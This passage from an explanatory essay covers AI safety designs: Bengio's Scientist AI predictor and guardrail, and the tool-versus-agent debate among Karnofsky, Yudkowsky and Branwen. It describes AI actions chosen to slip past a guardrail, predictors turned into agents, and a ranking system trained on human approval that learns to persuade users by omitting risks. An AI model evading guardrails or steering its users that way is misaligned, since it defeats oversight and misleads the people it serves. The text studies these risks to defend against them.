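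The predictor has to be accurate about any action the AI being checked might propose, including actions chosen because they get past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as that AI. The guardrail also has to assess the combined risk of all the steps. If 100 steps each carry an independent 1% risk, every step would pass a 5% threshold, but the chance of at least one accident is 63%.

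A prediction can also change what it predicts, for example when a forecast that a bank will collapse causes a run on the bank. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. If the conditions in a question contradict each other, the probability is undefined and any answer would fit, so the guardrail rejects the question.

The full system does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues planned to start by adapting existing language models as guardrails and later train a predictor from scratch. As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in specialised fields. *AI Safety* describes training data that records a company's claim that its product is safe as evidence that the company said so, not that the product is safe.

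Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero announced a formal safety case for the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Critics reply that other AI systems are advancing so quickly that Scientist AI may come too late to matter.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) presents a safety case that offers guarantees against goals arising inside the predictor. It acknowledges that someone could still use the predictor as part of an agent.

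### When a predictor becomes part of an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen. A program repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the new observations to its next query. A planner follows the same cycle in model predictive control.

They identify three properties of an agent: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. In the kitchen robot, the simulator supplies much of the intelligence, the scoring rule supplies the preference, and the motors supply the ability to act. The whole robot is therefore an agent by this definition, although no single part is. But each property comes in degrees, and a robot that can only move glasses is a very limited agent that poses little danger.

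In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could build AI systems that work out the best action and explain it to a person but don't execute it. He called these systems tools and distinguished them from agents, which execute the action themselves. Google Maps is a tool because it recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that tools might provide most of the benefits of advanced AI with much less risk, and he criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied those risks, for neglecting the idea.

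Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* that few plans are as easy to check as a route on a map. A plan for curing a disease could have more consequences than anyone could read. The program would have to select which consequences to mention, which requires a good model of what people care about. Building a safe tool would therefore involve much of the same problem as building a safe agent.

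Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents would tend to replace even safe tools. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person's approval, so it is faster and cheaper to use. It can also become more capable, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

Whether people can approve each action depends partly on how fast the system must act. Among the systems already described, the fusion controller in Lausanne acts far too fast for anyone to approve each command, so people can only approve the controller as a whole before it runs. An office's cooling plant may need a new setting only once an hour, so a building manager could easily check each recommendation.

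The evidence on learning is more mixed. Hansen and Wang's planner improved more when the program looked for uncertain situations than when it acted at random. But a system can choose experiments without being allowed to run them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could propose the experiments most likely to settle a question, after a guardrail has screened them, and that people could then carry them out. This would be slower, but the delay may be worth accepting in medicine or biology.

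### Ranking plans for a person

Leaving the final decision to a person does not correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly scores the middle grip at 6.8, that grip will top the list whether the robot acts on the list or shows it to its owner. The owner can prevent the accident only by using information the simulator lacks, such as noticing that the glass is wet. If she sees only the simulator's predictions, or always approves the top option, the result will be the same as if the robot had acted alone.

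Ammann's plan for ARIA includes both a planning tool, whose recommendations come with guarantees that people can check against a formal model, and an automatic system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. If the model omits something important, a person using the planning tool can reject the recommendation, but in the automatic system the monitor has to detect the omission.

Safety also depends on how developers train the ranking system. If they reward it whenever a person accepts its top plan, training will favour plans and explanations that people find convincing, including those that leave out an unwelcome risk. The system would then have a tendency to steer its user's choices, and could affect the world through the user without controlling any motors. A reward for predicting results accurately does not favour persuasion.
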